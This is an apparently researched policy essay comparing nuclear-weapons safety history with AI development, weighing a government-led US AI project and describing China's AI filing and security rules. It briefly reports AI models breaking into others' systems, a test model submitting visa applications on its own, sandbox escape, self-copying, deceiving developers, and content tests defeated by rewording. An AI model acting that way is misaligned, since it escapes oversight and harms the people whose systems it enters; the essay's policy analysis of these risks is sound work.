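| Explosives that resist fire and impact | Palomares, 1966 | First weapons in 1979 | A quarter of all weapons in 1990; warheads on Trident submarines still lack them |
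| Coded locks against unauthorised use | An inspection in Europe, 1960 | Order for weapons in Europe in 1962 | Comparable codes for submarine missiles in the 1990s |

In 1974 Sandia warned the government that older weapons carried by aircraft might not be safe in an accident. One of them was the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a report to Congress, noted that the Air Force had temporarily taken it off alert bombers. This was 16 years after the warning, as the Cold War was ending. According to *Nuclear weapon safety*, the panel found that most US weapons would need modification to meet modern safety criteria unless the government retired them.

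In 1995, 34 years after the Goldsboro accident, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published by the campaign group Los Alamos Study Group, said that every weapon in the planned smaller stockpile was fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion. The improvement came largely from scrapping old bombs that the United States no longer needed.

Money was one reason for the delay, but the armed forces also had military objections. They want a nuclear weapon to work always when the president orders it and never otherwise. A safety device might fail and prevent a launch. The Pentagon raised a similar objection to Claude's refusals. Fire-resistant explosives are also heavier for the same power, so the Navy would have had to accept a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile. Fear of the Soviet Union made these drawbacks seem larger.

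The government adopted coded locks faster than the other devices at first because the locks protected the president's control over the bombs, whereas the other devices mainly protected people who lived near the bombs. Visitors from Congress and Los Alamos had found that a single American sentry might be the only guard on a US bomb carried by an allied aircraft. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe 18 months later. The armed forces were slower to accept locks on weapons that only Americans handled.

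### Submarines

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from 1949 to 1982. He was under pressure to put nuclear submarines to sea before the Soviet Union did, but he also held a post in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so admirals who wanted a ship quickly could not simply overrule him on reactor safety. In 1954 a small steam pipe burst during a test on the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. The shipyard had fitted the wrong kind of pipe and could not say where else it had done so. Rickover had workers replace thousands of feet of suspect piping before the submarine sailed.

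In July 1961 the Soviet submarine *K-19* lost the cooling for one of its reactors at sea and had no backup system installed. Crew members improvised one in the reactor compartment, and eight of them died within weeks. The US Navy has never reported a reactor accident on that scale. Rivalry between the two countries put pressure on both navies, so it cannot explain the difference. Rickover's power to delay a ship is a better explanation, although the United States also had more money and industrial capacity.

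That power covered reactors but not the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963 the *Thresher* sank off New England with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint failed and let in water. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints and found 14% of those tested below standard. The Navy sent the *Thresher* to sea without testing the rest, about 400 of which were faulty if they failed at the same rate.

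Within eight months, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme covering everything that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it surface after flooding. Shipyards must document the materials and workmanship of each critical part, and the officials who certify a submarine are separate from those responsible for its schedule and cost. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and has lost one since, the *Scorpion*, in 1968.

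The *Scorpion* had no SUBSAFE certificate. The Navy had shortened its overhaul and postponed some of the safety work to return it to service sooner. Nobody has established why it sank, so completing the work might not have saved its 99 crew. Even so, the Navy had sent a submarine to sea without fully applying a hard lesson it had learned less than five years earlier.

### What happened when the rival fell away

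If fear of a rival takes time away from safety, we would expect caution to return when the rival drops out. The Manhattan Project is a good test of this because its scientists had joined mainly to build the bomb before Germany did. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had strong evidence that Germany was not close to having a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he heard this and left on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have left the project at that time for reasons of conscience. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls that most of his colleagues stayed, some from scientific curiosity and others because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. He had also heard Groves say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

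The project did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, later testified that the staff had never worked harder than in the period that followed. Officials now wanted to test the bomb before President Truman met Stalin in July, and they had already spent close to two billion dollars on the project.

From late 1944 the United States had a very secure lead over Germany in developing the bomb, but it did not use that lead to work more safely. This counts against the expectation that a national lead in AI would give a country more time to correct mistakes. The war with Japan limits the comparison, because soldiers were dying every day and a delay of some months could have led to many more deaths. A country with a lead in AI in peacetime would have less justification for avoiding such a delay.

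The American lead over the Soviet Union was short. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got round the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind and leave them little time.

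Caution returned after 1945, at least at Hanford. Iodine emissions there fell sharply before the Soviet test, and officials planned the Green Run soon after it. This timing fits the idea that rivalry between states leads officials to accept more risk, but emissions fell partly because engineers had learned how to clean the exhaust, and the Green Run was a single event. The removal of the SRAM-A from alert bombers in 1990 fits the same pattern. These cases suggest that safety improves when a rivalry fades, but that the improvement can take years and does not happen while officials can find another reason to hurry.

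### Why some programmes learned faster

| Case | Who bore the harm | Who could demand a correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments by hand | Laboratory staff | Managers and colleagues | Nine months to a ban |
| *Thresher* | The crew | The Navy, Congress and the families | Eight months to a new programme |
| Castle Bravo | Islanders and Japanese fishermen | At first, mainly foreign governments and the press | Nine years to a treaty |
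| Mayak | Villagers | Almost nobody outside the state | 32 years to an admission |
| Green Run | Residents downwind | Hanford's safety staff | 37 years to disclosure |

The figures in the last column are only a rough guide because they measure different things, and a treaty is harder to achieve than a laboratory rule. Still, correction came soonest when the victims worked for the organisation and it could not hide their deaths from the people who mattered to it, and latest when the victims did not know what had happened to them.

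The authority to stop work did not help much by itself. Slotin could have called off his own demonstration. Jack Healy, who decided to go ahead with the Green Run in poor weather, worked in the division responsible for radiation safety and remembered no pressure from the Air Force. Rickover and the SUBSAFE inspectors differed in that they could stop work that other people wanted to finish.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories about dangerous technologies. One holds that an organisation can be extremely reliable if its leaders put safety first, install backups, train their staff well and learn from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and which leave little time to intervene. Sagan found more support for the second theory in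 the archives, although he had expected the good safety record of US nuclear forces to support the first.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, that was climbing the fence. This set off sabotage alarms at other bases. In Wisconsin someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for pilots to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer learned of the mistake and stopped them on the runway.

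Sagan also shows that backups can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule was there to watch an early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the radar from a broken cable. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have seen exactly what they expected from an attack. Staff often failed to learn from such events because units hid their mistakes from headquarters and investigators preferred to blame an individual.

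Scholars of reliable organisations replied that no US nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which is hard to attribute to luck alone. Both sides may be partly right, since one-point safety prevented a nuclear explosion when the bombs' conventional explosives detonated at Palomares and Thule, but the outcome at Goldsboro depended on one switch. A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety if nobody knows how close the near misses came.

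These cases support the claim that states can hide their errors for a long time. They are weaker evidence that states are worse than firms in this respect. Asbestos companies, for example, concealed what they knew about the danger to workers for decades, and none of the cases shows how a private firm would have handled the same bombs.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has many uses across the economy, outsiders cannot easily detect it, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. She thinks the comparison can still be useful, because we can learn about AI from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the history, but we would still need to work out which lessons apply to AI.

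*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the release of a powerful general-purpose AI model. Governments never sold the bombs to the public, and a few thousand trained people handled them, so a fault like the one at Goldsboro could stay secret. Millions of people use AI models, and they find many faults that a developer would miss or prefer to hide. They also suffer from those faults and can use the models to harm others. The history is therefore a better guide to AI that stays inside a laboratory or a classified military programme, where few outsiders can see what goes wrong, than to AI released to the public.

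Bombs also did not help to design their successors. A 1961 bomb posed much the same dangers in 1977, so engineers who took 16 years to produce a fix could still use it. An AI developer whose model helps build the next one may have weeks before the fault changes or the old model goes out of use. A delay as long as those in the Cold War would leave no time to correct it. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user in a day, while the armed forces had to modify or replace thousands of warheads one by one. In AI, finding a fault and a reliable fix is likely to take longer than distributing the fix, whereas distribution was often the slower step for bombs.

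The physics of the bomb was well understood compared with AI. Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate how fast heated air loses energy, and weapon designers could aim for a chance of accidental nuclear explosion below one in a million. AI developers have no equations for calculating how often a model will break out of a test environment, so they depend mostly on tests and on watching what models do.

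That puts them closer to the planners of Castle Bravo, who had one earlier explosion to go by and could not find most of its fallout. They assumed the missing fallout would do no harm. A developer can make the same mistake by concluding that a model has no dangerous behaviour because tests found none, without checking whether those tests could have detected it.

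## Whether a government-led AI project would leave more time for correction

Some people want the United States to build its most powerful AI in a single government project, as it built the atomic bomb. US developers could then stop racing one another, and the project could use part of the US lead over China to find and fix faults. But the bomb programme did not slow down after Germany fell behind, so the people running an AI project may not slow down for safety just because they are ahead.

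A *government-led project* is frontier AI development that a state owns, merges or directs. It could take four forms:

- *Full nationalisation*: the government buys or seizes the frontier developers and runs them itself.
- *A merged public–private project*: the developers pool their staff, models and computing power in one programme under government direction, while private investors keep a share of the profits.
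- *State shareholding*: the government owns part of each company, but executives go on running it.
- *Control through contracts and emergency powers*: the companies stay private and separate, and the government influences their work through purchases, export controls and production orders.

Only nationalising or merging the US developers could end the race between them. If the government only held shares in the companies or contracted with them, they would still compete for customers and staff. The term *soft nationalisation* often means control through contracts and emergency powers, but Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026) uses "soft" for shareholding and profit-sharing.

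### Who wants such a project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to start one by 2027 or 2028 and to bring in the leading laboratories and cloud companies, much as it works with defence contractors. In his view, a start-up could neither protect superintelligence from Chinese spies nor be trusted to control it. He also thought a country with a secure lead of one or two years could spend some months of it on alignment, which a lead of only a month or two would not allow.

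In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the military's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, these measures would give the government control only through contracts and emergency powers. The companies would keep competing, with more money and fewer shortages, and neither measure deals with testing, so the programme would probably leave less time to correct mistakes.

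Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, although he did not think this likely on the current trajectory. Futurism reports his remark alongside one from Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, who thinks nationalisation will follow if technology companies take people's office jobs and refuse to work with the military. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so both men may have been thinking about coercion as much as safety.

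By June the discussion had moved to whether the public should own shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. President Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" giving the public a stake in AI companies, according to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). A month later Altman was suggesting that each leading company give 5% of its shares to a public fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

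Ackerman (2026) writes from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* and is more concerned with danger and power. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and he wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them. This would be legally difficult, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953 and the US constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A president who wanted to nationalise an AI company would probably need a new law and a great deal of money.

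A project's purpose would affect how its managers treated delay. If Congress told them to beat China, they would have to justify every pause. If it told them to earn money for the public, a pause would cost the public some of that money. Of these proposals, only Aschenbrenner's includes extra time for alignment among the reasons for a government-led project.

### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

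The US government has started two programmes that sound like a government-led AI project, but neither one is.

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and hopes to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The mission's teams are building a platform that combines federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI agents. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, stresses in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that it is AI "for science, for engineering". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are partners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), but they still compete to build frontier models.

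The Genesis Mission supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other support. These commitments total less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee instead proposed capping mission-related work at about $468 million, and Congress had not agreed on a final figure by late November.

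The Genesis Mission has little effect on how long developers test frontier models, because its teams have no authority over a company's schedule. The teams use AI to attack and defend their own platform, which may produce useful security tests.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a task force of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump had said he would model the force on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will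 not function as an AI research laboratory.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The task force's members held the December meeting that set dates under the White House Accord, according to CNA.

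The force's planned reporting system could help developers correct mistakes. Companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around a model's safeguards, and officials could alert other developers whose models might have the same fault. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that ignored them.

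Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with threats from its adversaries. If the government built a merged project around the force, the same officials would be responsible for keeping the lead and for deciding how much of it to give up for safety.

Two other bodies have similar names. The Justice Department's task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is its existing AI office, renamed.

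### How much time a merger could free

A leading US developer that stops work alone can expect to lose first place after about seven weeks, because another American company is close behind. A merged project would have no such competitor, so it could stop for up to seven months before a Chinese developer caught up, about five and a half months longer.

A merger could also change how fast both countries move. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that China might merge its own developers in response, and might do so more efficiently. Suppose the US project works for *T* months before it reaches a model that calls for a long stop. Let *L* be the lead at the start, in months of progress at today's speed. Let *u* and *c* be the proportional changes in US and Chinese speed after the merger. China then draws level after

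Longest stop = (*L* + *T* × (*u* − *c*)) / (1 + *c*)

The upper part of the fraction is the lead that remains when the stop begins. Dividing by 1 + *c* allows for China closing the remaining gap at its new speed. With a lead of seven months and 12 months of work before the stop, the results are:

| Effect of the merger on speed | Lead when the stop begins | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
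| Both countries 25% faster | 7 months | 5.6 months |
| China 25% faster | 4 months | 3.2 months |
| China 25% faster, United States 10% slower | 2.8 months | 2.2 months |
| China 50% faster | 1 month | 0.7 months |

If China sped up by about 40% and US speed did not change, the longest stop would fall to seven weeks, and the merger would have gained no time. These invented cases leave out copying, which would make the stop longer, and theft, which could end the lead overnight.

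Nobody knows whether merging the US laboratories would speed up US AI research. Under Parrack's rough rule that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, five equal laboratories that pooled their computers would work about 2.2 times as fast as each did alone. The national gain would be smaller, since the laboratories already learn from one another and would still need computing power for customers. Forethought adds that bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could slow the project down.

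Forethought points out that faster development under a government-led project could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause later. In the meantime, however, each model would be replaced sooner, leaving less time to correct it. The later pause might also never happen, because a government that had merged its developers to beat China would find it politically harder to stop them just as the most powerful systems came within reach.

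Like a merger, a law requiring all US developers to stop at once would make a seven-month stop possible, and it would probably cause less alarm in Beijing. In 2024 Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing between Western developers. That now looks optimistic, because Congress still had not passed an AI law two years later. But legislators who cannot agree on compulsory tests are even less likely to agree on merging some of the country's largest companies.

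### What a single project would lose

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that competition is a way to find out which ideas work. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which technical approaches to support, and the country would lose the benefit of many firms trying different ones. The argument is mainly about innovation, but it also applies to safety.

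Suppose five teams each have a 40% chance of noticing a serious fault that all their models share. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 92%. To match that, a merged team would have to be more than twice as likely to notice the fault as any one of the five. Real teams use similar tests, so the advantage of having five is smaller, and a company that finds a fault may not tell its competitors.

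Separate teams also have more chances to cause an accident. If each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance that at least one has an accident is 23%. A single project that was equally careful would have a 5% chance. A merger could therefore reduce accidents that any one developer can cause, such as agents breaking into other people's systems, but it could also make it easier for everyone to miss the same fault.

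Secrecy would make missed faults harder to correct. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models in 2026, so other developers could look for the same problem. A classified project could keep its failures secret, as the US government did with the Green Run for 37 years. Aschenbrenner wants more secrecy to protect the lead from spies. It would do that, but it would also shut out outsiders who could find mistakes.

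A single chain of command could stop all US frontier work at once, or keep it going when it should stop. OpenAI's executives were free to halt training in September even though Trump wanted US laboratories to keep going. In a merged project, he or his appointee could have overruled them. Employees who thought a model was unsafe would also be unable to move to a more careful competitor, and Forethought notes that fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing.

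A merged project would probably alarm China more than several competing companies do. Forethought suggests that China might try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. An attack on the merged project could also halt most US progress, which would make the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe more tempting. The project would be easier to defend in some ways, with fewer systems to protect and more government help. Forethought expects theft to become harder but the motive for it stronger, so it is unsure whether China would be less likely to succeed. Criminals and smaller states would probably find the weights harder to steal.

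Allies might also react badly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks foreigners would distrust a company that the US government partly owned, much as Americans distrust Huawei. Buntz also quotes an executive who expects more Europeans to prefer Mistral, a French developer, as AI becomes a matter of national security. If Mistral grew strong enough to compete at the frontier, the merger would have removed several American competitors but helped create one that the US government could not stop.

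A project run jointly by several governments might cause less alarm, at least if China took part. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that idea, but most of the series is unfinished and Forethought does not plan to develop it further.

Forethought's main objection to a single Western project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitor selling similar models, the project could keep its best systems for itself and the government, and a small group might then use them to seize permanent control. People outside the project would also have less power to make it correct faults that harmed them, whereas competing companies have to take complaints more seriously when customers can leave.

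Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but it calls its analysis rough and thinks nobody should be very confident either way. It also puts the danger from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought that danger much greater might accept more concentrated power in return for extra months of safety work, provided the project would use them for that.

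### Shares and contracts

A government that only held shares would let company executives set the schedule, so the time available to correct mistakes would change little. The US government already has stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of the money has gone into a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. In November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia too, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

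Owning shares in an AI company could make a government less willing to order a delay. Suppose a two-month delay would cost the company $10 billion and spare the public an expected $3 billion of harm. A government with a 5% stake would lose $0.5 billion on its shares and still have good reason to order the delay. With a 50% stake it would lose $5 billion, more than the expected harm, so a treasury that wanted a good return would oppose the delay. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares a government in this position to a referee who has "a personal stake in the teams".

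If the government owned the same share of every developer, as Altman suggests, it would gain nothing when one took customers from another. Sanders's tax would cover only three companies, leaving out Google and Meta, so officials might favour those three. A *golden share*, such as the one the government obtained in US Steel in 2025, gives its holder special rights that can include a veto. A veto over unsafe releases would protect time for correction much better than an ordinary stake. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Biden administration official, who sees the government's existing stakes in AI suppliers as leverage for a president who wants to regulate the industry.

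A government can influence a company without owning shares in it. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, less than two weeks after removing him, and Mint reports allegations of intense White House lobbying. Trump considered Huang essential to the US lead over China. Contracts and emergency powers give officials even more influence, which they can use to increase or reduce the time available for correction. The Pentagon's target of using new models within 30 days leaves less time for military testing. A contract that required every supplier to pass the same long tests would protect that time. The US–China Commission wanted contracts to bring AGI sooner, and its programme would have needed such a testing requirement.

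### What would make officials spend the lead

| Form | Likely effect on correction time | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | Could rise by months, or fall if officials order a faster race | A safety authority that the project's managers cannot overrule |
| Merged project | Could rise by about five and a half months at today's speeds, less if China speeds up | An independent safety authority, outside testers and a published right to stop |
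| State shareholding | Little change, or a fall if the government wants quick returns | Equal stakes in all developers, with a veto over unsafe releases |
| Contracts and emergency powers | Falls if the government sets early delivery dates | The same minimum tests for every supplier |

An *independent safety authority* would have its own staff and budget, and the officials responsible for staying ahead of rivals could not dismiss its head for causing a delay. Rickover had something like this independence in the US Navy's reactor programme. The Super Intelligence Force lacks it because its members serve the president who told them to keep America ahead.

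Outside testers would replace some of the checking that competitors and customers do now. They could come from universities, METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, and they would need security clearances and permission to disagree in public. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute, which suggests that a merged project might not admit outside testers. Without them, nobody outside the project could tell whether a seven-month stop had produced better models or only a delay.

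A *published right to stop* would specify in advance who may halt the project, on what evidence, and who may restart it. The evidence could stay secret, but Congress and the public would learn that a stop had happened and could ask why it ended. Without such a rule, managers could quietly end a stop whenever China released a good model.

The government could still ignore all three safeguards. Forethought has seen no convincing account of what would make a single project respect its limits once it was extremely powerful. In a crisis, a government could drop its own internal rules more easily than it could abolish competition. Forethought therefore suggests a more limited design, in which the central project would only train the most capable models and test their safety. Several private companies would get access to models almost as good, adapt them and sell them. The race to train the most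 powerful model would end, but independent teams and millions of users would still look for faults, at least in the models they could use.

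## How Chinese party-state control affects the pace and safety of Chinese AI firms

A government can control AI companies closely without merging or buying them. China's frontier developers are mostly private companies that compete hard with one another, but the party-state can keep a chatbot off the market, cancel a company's sale to a foreign buyer and influence which chips it uses. If a strong state can make rival firms spend more time on safety, we would expect to see it in China.

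China has detailed AI rules and officials enforce them, although President Trump said in November that "China has no guardrails" except that "whatever President Xi says goes" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). But most of the rules concern a model's output and who can use the model, and few give developers more time to find out what it might do on its own.

### Who holds the controls

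| Instrument | Who uses it | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and its provincial offices | Delays public launches |
| Party committees | Communist Party members inside the company | Depends on the party's priorities |
| State funds and small shareholdings | Central and local governments | Usually speeds firms up |
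| Chip policy | Economic planners, the industry ministry and the CAC | Slows firms that have to use weaker domestic chips |
| Controls on exports and foreign deals | The commerce ministry and the state planning agency | Slows expansion abroad |

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists other bodies that have a say, including the police, the security ministry and the armed forces. One agency can therefore urge a company to hurry while another makes it wait.

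The party's constitution requires a party organisation in any company with at least three party members. The state also sometimes buys a small stake that comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Both arrangements let officials learn about a company's plans and object to them, but there is little public evidence that either has changed how long a company tests its models.

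Officials also try to keep people and technology in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. That December, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how a security review led to the deal's reversal.

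### What officials test before a launch

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file their models with the CAC and assess their security. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes how this works:

1. The company tests the model and submits its results, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
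2. It opens accounts so that the provincial CAC office can try the model before launch.
3. Officials, or possibly contractors, question the model.
4. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

The state tests a company's AI for safety, and the company cannot launch it until officials accept its fixes. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can keep trying. Some companies may therefore spend a long time repeating the process.

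Scholars disagree about how strict the system is. Angela Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese technology regulation, cites lawyers who say many firms only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks officials have turned registration into something close to a licence by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews fit Sheehan's description better for public chatbots, while Zhang's description fits the older registration system for algorithms, which the lawyers called largely a formality.

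The tests mainly cover content. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains a 2024 draft standard that lists 31 risks, with the strictest requirements for political content and discrimination. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse more than 95% of those it should refuse. Provincial officials often expect more, so the technology company NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and reach 97%.

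The standard does not require testers to try to trick the model, so a model could pass and still give a forbidden answer after several rounds of rewording. Anthropic found the same weakness in tests with a single prompt. Companies must repeat the assessment after an important update, which may catch a bad fix but could also discourage frequent repairs.

An earlier technical document had told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. It included no detailed tests for these dangers, and the draft standard dropped the reference to them.

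Approval takes about two months on average in Beijing, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If each round of safety iteration took 15 days, a company could complete four in that time, but it may use them all to correct its model's answers on political topics. It can also launch abroad while it waits.

The monthly number of approvals has risen quickly. MLex (2026) reports that 446 services completed filing in 2025, or about 37 a month. Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Cyberspace Administration registration of generative AI services* records 124 in July and August 2026, or 62 a month. Companies and officials may have become more efficient, or officials may be checking each service less thoroughly.

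### Whether the rules cover loss of control

Chinese officials take the danger of AI escaping human control seriously in their policy documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces this concern to a September 2024 safety framework, which said future AI might copy itself and seek power. A revised framework in 2025 added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

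These documents are weaker than the content rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 framework as more of a "declaration", and the 2025 version is not binding either. None of the three is known to require models to pass a loss-of-control test before launch.

Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls the speech his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers use the term. For the party, control can also mean political control or the use of domestic technology. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that some of what the Chinese state considers safe would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A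 model can pass a Chinese safety test by reliably hiding a historical event, even if it still deceives its developers.

Compliance Week argues that the Chinese government could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing security assessment once regulators wrote standards for what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must supply. Officials would also need the skills to judge that evidence, which differ from those needed to check a model's answers on political topics.

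Even then, filing would cover only services for the public in mainland China, not models that a company uses only for its own research. A Chinese developer could therefore have an accident inside the company, as OpenAI did, before it had to file anything.

### How control slows firms

The strongest evidence that the party-state can restrain private companies comes from before the AI boom, when regulators acted against some of the most powerful companies in China. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share sale in history. The following year they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, and ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York.

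Regulators can act just as quickly against AI products. A July 2026 newsletter by the law firm Merits & Tree reports that the first stage of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. New rules for services that imitate human companions took effect that month. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the date approached. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final rules ban virtual partners for children but drop some duties companies would have found hard to carry out.

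The government may also slow the use of AI at work. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes State Council guidelines that call for caution in labour-intensive industries and encourage an "unemployment buffer period" before large-scale adoption. A slower rollout would give companies time to correct an AI system before thousands of workplaces depended on it. But the guidelines are meant to protect jobs, so officials could allow a faulty system to spread quickly where workers are scarce.

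In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would cover many frontier models. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, or ranks among the world's top ten. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban all exports of AI that is very good at escaping sandboxes or copying itself.

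China's commerce ministry said its planned export controls would help keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The controls would do little to slow development, because companies could still build the restricted systems and use them in China. They could also reduce the time spent on testing. ChinaTalk points out that the export licence requirement would not cover models whose weights are already public, so companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

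### How control speeds them up

In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to spread the use of AI throughout the economy. The plan set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials who must meet such targets have reason to approve a system this year and wait for its faults to show up in use, much as the Pentagon's monthly progress reports encourage fast deployment.

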